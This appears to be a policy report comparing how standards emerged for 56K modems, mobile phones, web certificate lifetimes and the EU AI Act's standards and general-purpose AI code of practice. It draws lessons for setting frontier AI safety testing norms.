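The 3-2-0 example assumes that a company does better by following its rival than by going its own way. The modem makers may have been in that position, but internet service providers gained from choosing a different design from their rivals. Augereau and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this stopped the market from settling on one design. Modem sales in the first year were well below what the market could have supported, and they rose only after a committee introduced a common standard.

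### How lost sales hurried the committee

That committee belonged to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards. It set up an expert group on 56K modems in March 1997, soon after the first ones went on sale, so the companies were negotiating and competing at the same time. Greenstein and Rysman (2009), in *Coordination costs and standard setting*, examine how sales and negotiations affected each other. They argue that the usual account of a standards war, in which rivals compete until one wins or a standards body steps in, is misleading here. The modem makers took what this report calls the hybrid route.

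The ITU's *From competition to cooperation* cites a 3Com executive who said that companies wanted their own technology in the standard so that others would have to pay them licence fees. In September 1997 the experts failed to reach an initial agreement because they disagreed about how a modem should start a connection and about mapping, the way it encodes data as signals. They compromised on the start-up procedure in October, and in December they agreed to allow both sides' mapping methods.

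The ITU announced the technical specifications for the V.90 modem standard in *Agreement reached on 56K Modem standard* (1998), published on 6 February, 11 months after work began. Manufacturers could then start selling V.90 modems without waiting for formal approval in September. The whole process took 18 months, compared with more than three and a half years for the previous modem standard, V.34.

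Committee members attributed the speed to lost sales. John Magill, a vice-chairman of the ITU group responsible for the standard, said that "the market was drying up" because customers were waiting for a resolution. This fits the extended war of attrition model, in which companies concede sooner if waiting loses them money. Companies could also have turned to an American industry body for an interim standard if the ITU talks had failed.

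Giving way was also fairly cheap. In Computerworld's *Lucent and 3Com end 56K modem feud*, a spokesman for Lucent, which made chips for K56flex, said that neither company had wanted to give up its technology but that every K56flex modem could take a software upgrade, so conceding did not leave customers with useless equipment. AI evaluations are mostly software too, so a developer may be able to switch tests without great expense, although its old results would no longer be comparable.

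The evidence for market pressure is suggestive at best. It comes largely from the ITU's own publicity, and V.34 was a different technical problem at a time when few people used the internet. The contrast with AM stereo is still useful, because customers held back in both cases, but the modem makers had a committee where they could respond to their losses by negotiating a deal, while Kahn and Motorola went to court.

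### Mobile phones: one standard or several

The second-generation mobile phone systems of the 1990s were the first to carry calls digitally. European telephone authorities began work on a common system, GSM, in 1982. They settled its basic design in 1987, and the first network opened in 1991. The FCC let American operators choose their own digital standards, and they built networks with several.

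The main rival technologies were TDMA, which gives each call short time slots on a shared frequency, and CDMA, which lets calls use the same frequencies at the same time and separates them by codes. GSM is a form of TDMA. Farrell and Simcoe describe the result as a stalemate in which each technology gained a significant share of the world market.

A stalemate is less harmful for phones than for stereo radios, because people on different networks can still call each other. American customers often needed a new phone to change operators and could not travel with one as easily as Europeans could, but their phones were still useful. Farrell and Simcoe note that when a market never settles on one standard, it can be a sign that compatibility mattered less than people had thought.

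Comparing how fast Europeans and Americans bought phones would not isolate the effect of the standard. American customers usually paid for calls they received, for example, while in Europe the caller paid. The regions also differed in prices, the number of operators and the quality of their older networks.

Competition may have had a longer-term benefit. Third-generation networks, including Europe's, used forms of CDMA. If the United States had imposed a TDMA standard around 1990, companies would have lost a large market in which to show that CDMA worked. But a government mandate also helped to establish CDMA, because South Korea made it the national standard. Any benefit was temporary, because fourth-generation networks used another method.

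In *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry*, Besen and Johnson (1986) conclude that formal standard-setting, by a government or a private body, may be especially important when users don't know what others prefer and no technology is clearly favoured, as with AM stereo in 1982. They also advise against mandatory standards while the technology is changing rapidly, as it was in mobile phones. Tests for frontier AI meet both conditions, which points towards a formal standard that stays voluntary at first.

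### How far three famous cases go

| Episode | Speed | Agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM stereo | More than 11 years from the FCC's refusal to an official standard | Nearly complete among stereo stations, then compulsory | No clearly better system |
| 56K modems | 11 months to a technical agreement, 18 to formal approval | Yes, by compromise | The rival designs performed equally well |
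| Mobile phones, Europe | About 5 years to the basic design, 9 to the first network | Yes | Worked well, but the next generation used CDMA |
| Mobile phones, United States | No common standard | No | Gave CDMA a large market |

The market was slowest in AM stereo, where the basic model predicts a decision within months. A committee was quickest in 56K modems, where the members were already losing sales. So neither route has a fixed speed. How long a decision takes seems to depend more on who loses from a delay and whether they can end it.

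These cases are famous, however, and people tend to remember long or expensive fights. Historians rarely study a market that settles on one design in a few months, or a committee that dissolves without publishing anything. The three episodes can therefore show that an outcome is possible and help explain how it came about, but not how often it happens. The modem study supports a firmer claim about internet providers because it covers thousands of local markets, though they all belong to one episode.

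The cases are even weaker evidence on whether markets choose well. Economists still disagree about the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which some regard as an inferior design that won through an early lead. Farrell and Simcoe point out that settling the question would require something like a random early lead in a contest between designs of clearly different quality, and such cases are hard to find. In AM stereo the experts could not agree on which system was best, and the 56K designs performed identically, so neither contest could have shown the market choosing badly.

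## Web security certificates: a committee whose members can act alone

Limits on how long a website's security certificate can last are meant to protect people, so they are closer to an AI safety norm than modem design is. They also came about by the hybrid route. A committee of certificate issuers and browser makers twice voted down a 398-day limit. Apple imposed that limit on its own in 2020, and in 2025 the committee voted without opposition to lower it to 47 days.

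### What a certificate does

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site proves this with a certificate, a small file that links its web address to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the address and then signs the certificate. The site holds a matching secret key. Anyone who steals that key can pose as the site until the certificate expires, so shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use it.

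This works best if the site changes its key at every renewal, as Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) recommends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also favors short-lived certificates because someone who sells a web address may still hold a valid certificate for it, and because old certificates keep weak cryptography in use. Phasing out MD5, an insecure signature method, took five years because certificates could last that long.

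A short certificate lifetime also limits the damage from an issuer's mistakes. In 2019 an issuer could rely on its check of an applicant for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a faulty check could do harm for four and a half years. Under the limits planned for 2029, the two periods will fall to 10 and 47 days.

Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why this is not enough. Issuers don't always revoke certificates on time, and a browser usually has to check with another server, which may be slow or fail to answer, to find out whether a certificate is still good. The browser can enforce an expiry date using only a clock.

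### Two groups of voters

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate issuers and companies whose software relies on certificates, mainly browser makers. A change to its rules needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. The week of discussion, week of voting and 30-day patent review for a change add up to 44 days, compared with 38 weeks of default periods at ISO and IEC.

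But the Forum can't make a browser accept a certificate. Each browser maker keeps its own list of trusted issuers and sets its own conditions for staying on it. A browser maker that loses a vote can therefore still impose its rule on everyone who wants to reach its users.

### Two failed votes and a decision by Apple

In the 2000s customers could buy certificates that lasted six or eight years, according to the issuer Sectigo. By 2017 the maximum was 39 months, and Google proposed cutting it to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that Let's Encrypt was the only issuer to vote in favour, and the browser makers split evenly. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot* reports that Microsoft agreed with the direction but voted no because it thought the new limit was too short to be workable.

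Issuers already suspected that the vote might not settle the matter. Voting no for the issuer Comodo, Alden (2017) quoted a warning in *Ballot 185 (Revised)* that browser programs would require the change if the Forum didn't agree to it, and asked whether Google would impose the limit whatever the result. Google didn't do so that year. Five days after the vote, Bailey (2017), in *Ballot 193*, proposed a compromise limit of 825 days on behalf of the issuer Entrust Datacard. The proposal passed on 17 March with no votes against and applied from March 2018, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017). Mozilla abstained. Its representative, Markham (2017), had argued in *Certificate lifetimes* that a compromise with no plan to reach 13 months would suggest that further cuts were years away.

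Google tried again in 2019. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) shows that this time all the browser makers voted for a 398-day limit, but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against it. Five months later, Apple told the Forum that it would enforce the limit itself. The Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) show that the limit would start on 1 September 2020 and apply only to new certificates.

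Google supported Apple at the meeting and announced in June, in *Certificate Lifetimes*, that its Chrome browser would apply the same limit from the same day. Mozilla said in July that it intended to go ahead even if the Forum voted no. It had surveyed every issuer it trusted, and all of them planned to comply.

By then the CA/Browser Forum was voting on *Ballot SC031* (2020), a package that would add several of the browser makers' own rules, including this one, to the common standard. The ballot passed on 16 July.

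| Vote | Proposed maximum | Issuers: yes, no, abstaining | Browser makers: yes, no, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

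### Down to 47 days

Apple proposed the 2025 ballot, and Google, Mozilla and Sectigo endorsed it. Formal discussion began on 28 January, and the new rules took effect on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*). They lower the maximum certificate lifetime in three steps. In the table below, the third column assumes that thieves are equally likely to steal a key at any point in a certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate. The last column shows the least work an organisation with 1,000 certificates can expect.

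| Maximum life | Applies from | Average time a stolen key stays useful | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 days | March 2018 | 413 days | 440 |
| 398 days | September 2020 | 199 days | 920 |
| 200 days | March 2026 | 100 days | 1,830 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 50 days | 3,650 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 24 days | 7,770 |

Issuers seem to have managed the 2026 step easily. DigiCert switched to 199-day certificates on 24 February, nearly three weeks early. Stanford University told its site operators in *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* that almost all issuers and browser makers were following the rule. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, plans to stay ahead of the schedule. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

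It is too early to judge the burden on websites. A 200-day certificate issued on the first day of the new limit expired on 1 October 2026, so many operators have only just begun to renew more often. Pogorelec (2026), in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*, reports research by DigiCert, which sells tools for automating renewals and so has an interest in the subject. In October GoDaddy began revoking 404,607 certificates, which Baran (2026), in *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures*, attributes to a mismatch with the company's published policies rather than to the shorter lifetimes.

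### What acting alone changed

In Farrell and Saloner's model, a committee can do better when its members are free to act alone, and here that freedom ended a deadlock. The 398-day limit stalled for three years after Google first proposed it, then took effect within about six months of Apple's decision to enforce it alone.

Apple's decision also changed how issuers voted. Of the 20 that had opposed the limit in 2019, seven voted for the 2020 package, four voted against it, one abstained and eight did not vote. The seven may have voted yes while still opposing the limit, because a no vote could no longer keep two-year certificates in use and the package spared issuers from piecing together each browser maker's separate rules. Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, voted yes on behalf of the Greek issuer HARICA but still called the limit controversial.

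In 2025 issuers voted before any browser maker had imposed the 47-day limit. None voted against it, and six that had opposed the 2019 ballot voted in favour. Issuers had reason to expect that Apple would impose the limit anyway if they voted it down. Ristić (2025) writes in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* that Apple was so dominant in 2020 that issuers had no choice. But the 2025 ballot also gave them nearly four years to reach the final limit, while the 2019 ballot would have taken effect in about seven months. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the change came from Apple's power rather than the slower schedule.

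Certificates differ from the model because browsers can set different limits without becoming incompatible. Two firms that commit to different file formats end up with incompatible products, but a 398-day certificate also works in a browser that allows 825 days, so the strictest major browser sets the limit for everyone. Some safety norms work the same way, since an AI model that has passed 100 hours of testing also satisfies a buyer who asks for 50. But if two buyers each insist on a different test, the developer has to run both.

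The power to act alone wasn't enough in 2017, when the browser makers disagreed. By 2019 they all supported the limit, so Apple could expect the others to follow. Going first would have been riskier if sites could have blamed Safari, Apple's browser, for errors that no other browser showed.

### Objections about cost and power

The main objection was the work involved in renewing certificates more often. *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019) cites surveys in which three issuers asked their customers about the 398-day limit. Of the 3,850 organisations that replied, 82 percent opposed it. At least 70 percent of DigiCert's and Entrust Datacard's customers did not automate renewals at all.

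The surveys measured the burden on website owners but didn't ask the people who visit their sites, whom the rule protects. One reply in a mailing-list exchange in Sleevi (2019), *Ballot SC22*, was that the answers showed how poorly many organisations managed their certificates, and that renewing by hand twice as often would not cause severe disruption. Google added that many issuers had promised extra certificates at no extra charge. These replies are fairly convincing for yearly renewal but weaker for a 47-day limit, which makes automation almost unavoidable. When Apple was drafting that proposal, the newsletter publisher Feisty Duck pointed out that some leading web server software had no built-in support for automatic renewal, and that some devices take years to replace.

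Bailey also complained that the 2019 proposal came without a comprehensive security analysis. That complaint has some force, because the ballots describe real weaknesses but don't estimate how many attacks shorter certificate lifetimes would prevent. He also suggested a new committee to agree on when to shorten lifetimes, but this would have given the issuers another chance to hold out against the change.

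The other objection is to the browser makers' power. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice to website operators, describes the Forum as "primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft, and Mozilla". Website operators have no vote of their own. Apple's limit applied to every application on its devices, so an iPhone user could not avoid it by switching browsers.

One company's rules can also be unclear or change without much warning. Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to state publicly that issuing a certificate that lasted longer than the new limit would count as a violation, which its announcement hadn't made clear. More recently, Google told issuers to remove a feature from certificates by June 2026, then extended the deadline to March 2027. HARICA had copied the first date into its own policy and forgot to update it, so it had to revoke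 certificates that violated only that policy.

In the browser makers' defence, issuers are paid by websites, and somebody has to act for the people who visit those sites. A browser maker also has some reason to be careful, since users will be annoyed if too many sites stop working. That helps protect website owners from rules that cause visible failures, but does little about rules that only take up their time.

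### Gatekeepers for frontier AI

A gatekeeper is a company that others must satisfy to reach their customers. Safari had about 18 percent of the browser market in 2020, by Helme's estimate, but few websites would buy a certificate that didn't work for nearly a fifth of their visitors. Because there were so few browser makers, a handful of decisions set the rule for the whole web.

Enforcement also required no judgement. Google defined the limit as 398 days of exactly 86,400 seconds each, and advised issuers to stop at 397 to be safe. Chrome rejects a certificate that exceeds the limit, and Google offers companies no setting to override this. Google may also stop trusting the issuer. Complying was easy for issuers, and existing certificates kept working, so browsers seldom had to reject a certificate.

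Frontier AI has some possible gatekeepers. A few large cloud providers rent out much of the computing power that AI companies use, and they could refuse to run any model that hasn't had a recent safety test. Apple and Google could set a similar requirement for their app stores. Governments, banks and other large buyers could require a test in their contracts, and insurers could require one as a condition of cover.

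Cloud providers, app stores and large buyers all control access less fully than browser makers do. A developer with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud provider, and one that sells through a website doesn't need an app store. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. An app store may not know which model an app uses, because the model usually runs on a distant server. Large buyers can check more closely, but only what they buy.

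Gatekeepers in AI also have more to lose. When Apple refused two-year certificates, websites got shorter ones. A cloud provider that turns away a leading developer may lose a huge customer to a rival, which puts it in the same position as a company that adopts a costly safeguard alone. Google would also have a conflict of interest. It develops frontier models, rents out computing power and runs an app store, so it would be enforcing the rule on both its competitors and itself.

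The hardest condition to meet is having a measurable rule. A computer can read a certificate's expiry date, but it can't determine from a model's files whether the model is safe. But a cloud provider could automatically check that a recognised evaluator had signed a test report for that exact version of the model within the past 90 days. Like the certificate limit, this would be a process norm. A valid certificate shows that someone recently checked who controls a web address, but a fraudster can still get one for a fraudulent site.

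Such a rule would be only as good as the test and the evaluators behind it, and the gatekeepers would have to agree on which evaluators to trust. But an expiry date would help when tests become outdated. If a committee replaced an old test with a better one, every model would have to pass the new test within 90 days for the gatekeepers to keep accepting it.

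## The EU AI Act: late standards and a quicker code

The European Union's AI Act allows an unusually direct comparison because two very different groups wrote its technical details. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relied on two standards bodies that work by consensus. By October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the European Commission asked for standards, the bodies had completed one standard. For general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, a panel of independent experts wrote a code of practice in about nine months. Nearly a thousand people took part, but they did not vote on the text.

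Both groups consulted widely before companies committed to anything, and a law backed both. They are therefore two versions of the committee approach, and comparing them provides little evidence about markets.

### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. For example, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must make the system accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act doesn't give a figure. The EU has divided the work between lawmakers and standards bodies in this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

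A standard takes legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

Companies may ignore the standards and show in some other way that they comply with the Act, but Kroet reports in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the Commission expects this to be harder. A company therefore benefits a good deal if the standard resembles what it already does, because it gets legal protection without changing much. Vested interests of this kind make committees slow.

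### The committee

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

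Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen. Experts join through their national standards body and write the drafts in working groups. The national bodies then normally vote twice, first during a public consultation called the Enquiry and later in a Formal Vote on the final text. Seven Commission officials observe the work and may advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote.

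Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied by citing the committee's own survey, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Both could be right, because a company that pays several people to work on a draft full time may have more influence than a larger number of occasional volunteers. Some members also work as consultants, and the campaigners want them to disclose their clients.

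Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the committee doesn't publish its minutes or its members' employers, and the Commission said it had no official figures on them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

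### How the deadline slipped

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. By that month the expected completion date had moved to August, and Euronews (2025) reported that the standards bodies would need until 2026. The Commission issued a revised request in June. Slides by the committee's secretariat, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026. Companies were due to start complying that same month, so they would have had no time to prepare even if the committee had met its deadline.

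By the autumn of 2025 the drafts had reached different stages. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that a working group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft on 14 October. The groups working on datasets and bias hoped to have working drafts in December, two and a half years after the original request.

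The boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC then intervened. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two further measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out:

- Small groups of experts who were already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would see each draft only for information and final comments.
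- If a draft passed the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the Enquiry in the next edition, which it would start at once.

The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The second measure also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard with faults that people had already pointed out. That may be acceptable if the next edition follows quickly, but if the Commission cited the faulty standard, companies that followed it would have a presumption of conformity in the meantime.

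Several of the people leading the drafting objected in writing that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that committee members warned the measures could have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that everyone could still comment at the Enquiry. The committee's chair tried to address the objections in a plan for carrying out the measures.

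The critics also had a practical point, that a shortcut early in the process may only move the delay to a later stage. If the experts who lost an argument in the working group feel that the boards bypassed them, they can reopen it through their national bodies, which vote at the Enquiry.

### One standard by October 2026

The first standard to take legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission's citation of it applied from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff keep updated, still listed the other requested standards as under development.

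EN 18286 had its working group's unanimous support exactly a year before it took effect. The Enquiry ended on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June and published it in July, and the Commission cited it in October. Nobody in the working group was holding out during those 12 months, so a war of attrition there can't explain the delay. The delay was also longer than the whole drafting of the code of practice.

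The standard didn't need an emergency drafting group, because the ordinary process had already produced an agreed text. It is also mostly a process norm, covering how a company should organise and document its AI work. The six delayed drafts covered subjects such as bias, datasets and trustworthiness, where a standard has to come closer to specifying how good a system must be.

### Why the other standards took longer

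The secretariat says in its slides that the standards are late because they are complex and the first of their kind, because consensus takes time, and because many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith adds in his newsletter that the standards bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art.

AI's novelty plausibly explains some of the delay. An expert on bias can't write down what the industry already does if the industry has no settled method. But Smith also mentions the EU's cement standard, whose revision had dragged on for more than a decade, so the European system can be slow even when the technology is old.

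The law was also changing. The Commission sent its first request 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, so the committee started writing details for requirements that lawmakers hadn't finished. The Commission replaced the request in 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The committee later changed the scopes of its drafts on trustworthiness and risk management.

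Limited resources probably affected who could take part as well as how fast the work went. At a hearing held by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, the trade union adviser Guido De Jongh said that the fees for joining standards bodies keep non-commercial groups out. The EU does fund some representation, giving an average of €1.65 million a year to a body that represents small businesses in standard-setting, €1.37 million to one for consumers, €833,000 to one for environmental groups and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation. These sums cover every subject from toys to machinery, so only part can go to AI.

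It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from conflicting stakes. JTC 21's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't measure this as Simcoe did at the IETF. The closest they can come is to compare the committee's drafts, which were all written under broadly the same rules and the same Commission oversight. The quality management draft was ready long before those on bias and datasets, so the rules alone can't account for the difference. But bias is both harder to measure than good management and more likely to divide companies from civil society. Either complexity or conflict could therefore explain why the later drafts took longer, and it is difficult to separate the two without the minutes.

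### Why an existing international standard did not fill the gap

ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Adopting it would have saved the committee from writing EN 18286. The Commission looked into this and ruled it out because the standard and the Act had different objectives and concepts of risk.

In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred because of a disability. If few applicants will ever find out, the company using it might reasonably conclude that the tool poses little risk to its objectives, even though the risk to applicants is the same whether or not they find out.

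That is a good reason not to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance, but the Europeans didn't necessarily have to write everything themselves. They are developing some standards jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on logging. In 2024, however, JTC 21 declined to develop two of the key standards jointly, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* argues that global standards would not have undermined the Act's requirements. A third possibility was to adopt the international standard with a European supplement covering harm to people. Like a converter, this would have left companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 with less to change. It might not have been much faster, though, because the committee would still have had to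 agree on the difficult part, which is in the supplement.

### Does a deadline still work if it moves?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Most of those duties were due to start six days later. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, lawmakers name the late standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than they expected.

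The 3-2-0 example can show how much weaker a deadline becomes when negotiators expect an extension. Suppose two companies are still arguing on the last day, and each must either insist on its own proposal or give way. If one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 3. If both give way, they toss a coin and expect 2.5 each. If neither does, the deadline holds with probability *h* and both get nothing. Otherwise the regulator extends it and they resume the argument, which is worth 2 to each.

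Let *c* be the chance that a company gives way. A company is willing to do either when

2.5*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 3*c* + 2(1 − *h*)(1 − *c*), or *c* = 4*h* / (1 + 4*h*).

The middle column below shows the chance that at least one company gives way. The last column covers the case where each company also gains 0.5 from a postponement, because it can put off the cost of complying. In that case *c* is 1 − 0.2/*h*, or zero if *h* is below 0.2.

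| Chance that the deadline holds | Agreement on the last day | Agreement if companies gain from a postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% | 84% |
| 25% | 75% | 36% |
| 10% | 49% | 0% |

A deadline that may slip still works fairly well if companies only want to end the argument, but it works badly if they would rather have more time. Many companies that build high-risk systems probably want the extra time, since they save money for as long as the duties don't apply. Consumer groups and trade unions don't, and neither do companies that have already spent money on complying and want their competitors to do the same.

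The Commission's original proposal for postponing the duties, made in November 2025, could have made this worse. The duties would have started a fixed time after the standards or other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. A company could have gained more time by prolonging the committee's discussions. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so delay in the committee doesn't automatically postpone the duties. But lawmakers have already moved the dates once because the standards were late.

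There was still a fair case for moving the deadlines. Most of the companies that must comply have nobody on JTC 21, so they had no control over when the standards would be ready. If the duties had started without standards, these companies would have had to pay lawyers and consultants to work out what the Act required. The negotiators would have managed better because they know the drafts.

The Commission had another way to put pressure on the committee. The Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and these also give a presumption of conformity. That power could have made the Commission something like the neutral tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission said it had no plans to write any at that stage, though it might issue guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were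 unsatisfactory. Anyone holding out on the committee therefore knew that the Commission was unlikely to step in soon.

### A code written without a vote

The rules for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, a year earlier than the main high-risk rules. Lawmakers didn't expect standards by then, so the Act provided for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

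The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly a thousand people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including model developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

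The chairs wrote a draft, participants commented on it, and the chairs decided what to change. Unlike at ISO and IEC, objectors could not hold up the next draft. They could only try to persuade the chairs, or persuade the Commission and national governments to reject the result.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
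| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission endorses the code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce them |

The code was ten weeks late, but the duties started on time, even though dozens of European companies had called in early July for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The chairs finished about three weeks before the Commission could have replaced their work with its own rules. This fits the idea that a deadline works when missing it has consequences. But this is only one case, and the chairs may have finished in time because they didn't need anyone's agreement.

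### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The chapter contains ten commitments and draws heavily on the safety frameworks that leading companies had already published.

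A company that signs the chapter must write a framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company defines levels in advance and decides which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must act, which may mean not releasing the model.

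Before release, the company normally sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents. The first report on an incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

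Most of this is a process norm. Each company sets its own limit on how much help with a biological weapon is too much and defends it to the AI Office, so the chairs didn't have to agree on one. That saved time in 2025 but left more to argue about afterwards. For example, the commitment on who is responsible for managing risk inside a company asks providers to assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of how to interpret that one commitment, with a detailed checklist.

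### Who signed and who objected

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing from the first list.

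Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the same legal duties and show by other means that it does. Companies that sign can show this more easily and have a clearer idea of what the AI Office is likely to ask for. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers are only four months old, the number of signatures is stronger evidence that companies found the code acceptable than that they follow it.

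Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Civil society groups thought the chairs had conceded too much to the companies. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less access.

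They also objected to changes between drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in early 2025 because it thought the drafts did too little about threats to reliable information.

The separate workshops are easier to defend than the campaigners suggest, since only model providers know what their testing can do and what it costs. But the chairs had the final say on the text, so private access to them offered more influence than it would in a committee that votes. Publishing a full record of the workshops would have solved much of the problem without delaying the code.

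### How much quicker was the code?

The code took nine months, against more than three years for the standards. This comparison is too favorable to the code, because the standards cover ten subjects and apply to many thousands of different products, from exam software to medical devices, while the code's safety chapter concerns a handful of companies with similar products.

Comparing the code with EN 18286 alone is fairer. Both are mainly about how a company manages risk, and both have the Commission's approval.

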